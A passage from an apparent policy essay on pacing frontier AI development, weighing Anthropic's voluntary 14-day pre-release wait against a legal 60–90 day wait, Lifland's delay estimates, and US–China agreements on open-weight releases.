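The speed limit would legally require a longer version of the wait that Anthropic is trying out. It would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. This would create a stage at the start of a model's life, when companies now face the least outside scrutiny. It would not delay public release, which would depend on the testing rules.

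Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how much time these measures would gain. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty. His estimate for the legal wait generously assumes that it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
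| Legal wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company's other research continues. Even a delay of weeks can therefore have little effect if it stops only one activity. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is practical because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

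Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses similar arithmetic to criticize voluntary action. He imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

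Anthropic could answer that it wants a law because a company that waits 90 days by itself ends up with the 1 in the table. That explains why a voluntary wait has to be short, but not why it has to be only 14 days.

Rules can also protect companies already ahead. If a start-up has enough cash for six months, a 60-day wait uses up a third of it, while a company worth a trillion dollars is barely affected. If everyone waits equally long, the leader stays in the lead. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

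Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company seeking protection would probably leave both features out of its proposal. Mowshowitz, usually a critic of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with Amodei on both. The waiting period would also apply only to significantly more capable models, which few start-ups train. But lawmakers would have to keep raising that threshold, because a fixed one would soon cover ordinary companies as the whole field improved.

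### An agreement between the United States and China

US laws and agreements among American companies do not bind developers in China, so the final part of Amodei's September plan is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. So far the United States and China have taken a much smaller step. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help the two governments handle an accident, but it would not give either government evidence that the other's developers are delaying releases.

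Many people object to any slowdown because they think it would help China. Amodei takes this seriously, and he wants to keep US export controls on chips while the two countries talk. According to Mowshowitz, he also argues that the US has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills for this purpose, including one on chip security.

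How long the US can delay without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead, and estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone ranged from two months to CAISI's eight. A policy of slowing down until the lead is nearly gone could therefore allow a delay of almost any length within that range.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a broader version of this complaint. He agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the US is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. These are good objections to using "the lead" as a general reason for speed. They matter less for a single stage, because a developer that wants to give defenders time only needs to know when attackers will get a comparable cyber model.

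Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing the race.

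Amodei rejects such a pause as infeasible and undesirable. But a year is also longer than the eight months CAISI measured, so his plan requires either a longer lead or some cooperation from China. Those two aims can conflict, because tighter chip controls might lengthen the lead while making China less willing to cooperate. Bauschard asks how China would react if the US got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

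The American and Chinese governments face much the same choice as companies A and B, but with less assurance about what the other side is doing, since DeepSeek is unlikely to give an American evaluator inside access. A narrow deal on open weights would be easier to check than a general slowdown, because anyone can see when a company publishes weights, while training can stay secret. Each government could forbid its developers to publish the weights of models above an agreed level of cyber or biological capability until the models had passed certain tests.

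Detection would still come too late to recall the weights, so each government would have to enforce the rule at home. China might have some interest in doing so, because hackers can use open weights against Chinese hospitals and power stations as well as American ones. But it would give up some of the influence its companies gain when developers around the world build on their models.

### If a foreign developer publishes open weights anyway

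Suppose A and B are American companies that have agreed to keep their stages, and a foreign developer outside the agreement publishes the weights of a comparable model. Customers can now use that model while A and B wait. Say the value of waiting together falls from 5 to 3, the value of skipping alone falls from 4 to 3.5, and the other values stay the same. Each company would now skip its stage even if it were sure the other would wait.

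A voluntary agreement would probably collapse at this point, and evaluators could do little except report the collapse accurately. A law with a penalty of 1.5 would hold, because skipping alone would then be worth 2, less than the 3 from waiting together. The law would keep the stages in place, but American companies would lose some sales and attackers would still have the weights. The government could also forbid American cloud companies to host untested models. That would win back some customers and make the weights harder for novices to use, but it would not affect a hacking team with its own servers.

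The agreement could still have been useful before the foreign release. Suppose A planned to give defenders six months, B would have released a poorly protected model after two months without the agreement, and the foreign weights appear after five. An agreement that covers only the leading companies would then give defenders five months for repairs instead of two, though not the full six that A planned.

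After the foreign release, A's stage can no longer keep the capability from attackers who can run the weights, but it can still help A find faults in its own model and limit the harm those faults cause. Defenders may need early access even more, since attackers now have a comparable tool.

An agreement or law could set rules in advance for what happens if someone outside it releases a comparable model. Companies could then shorten the part of a stage that only keeps the capability from attackers, but would still have to finish testing their own models for faults. An outside evaluator would decide whether the rival's model was comparable. Under OpenAI's competitor clause, by contrast, the company that wants to loosen its safeguards makes that judgement itself.
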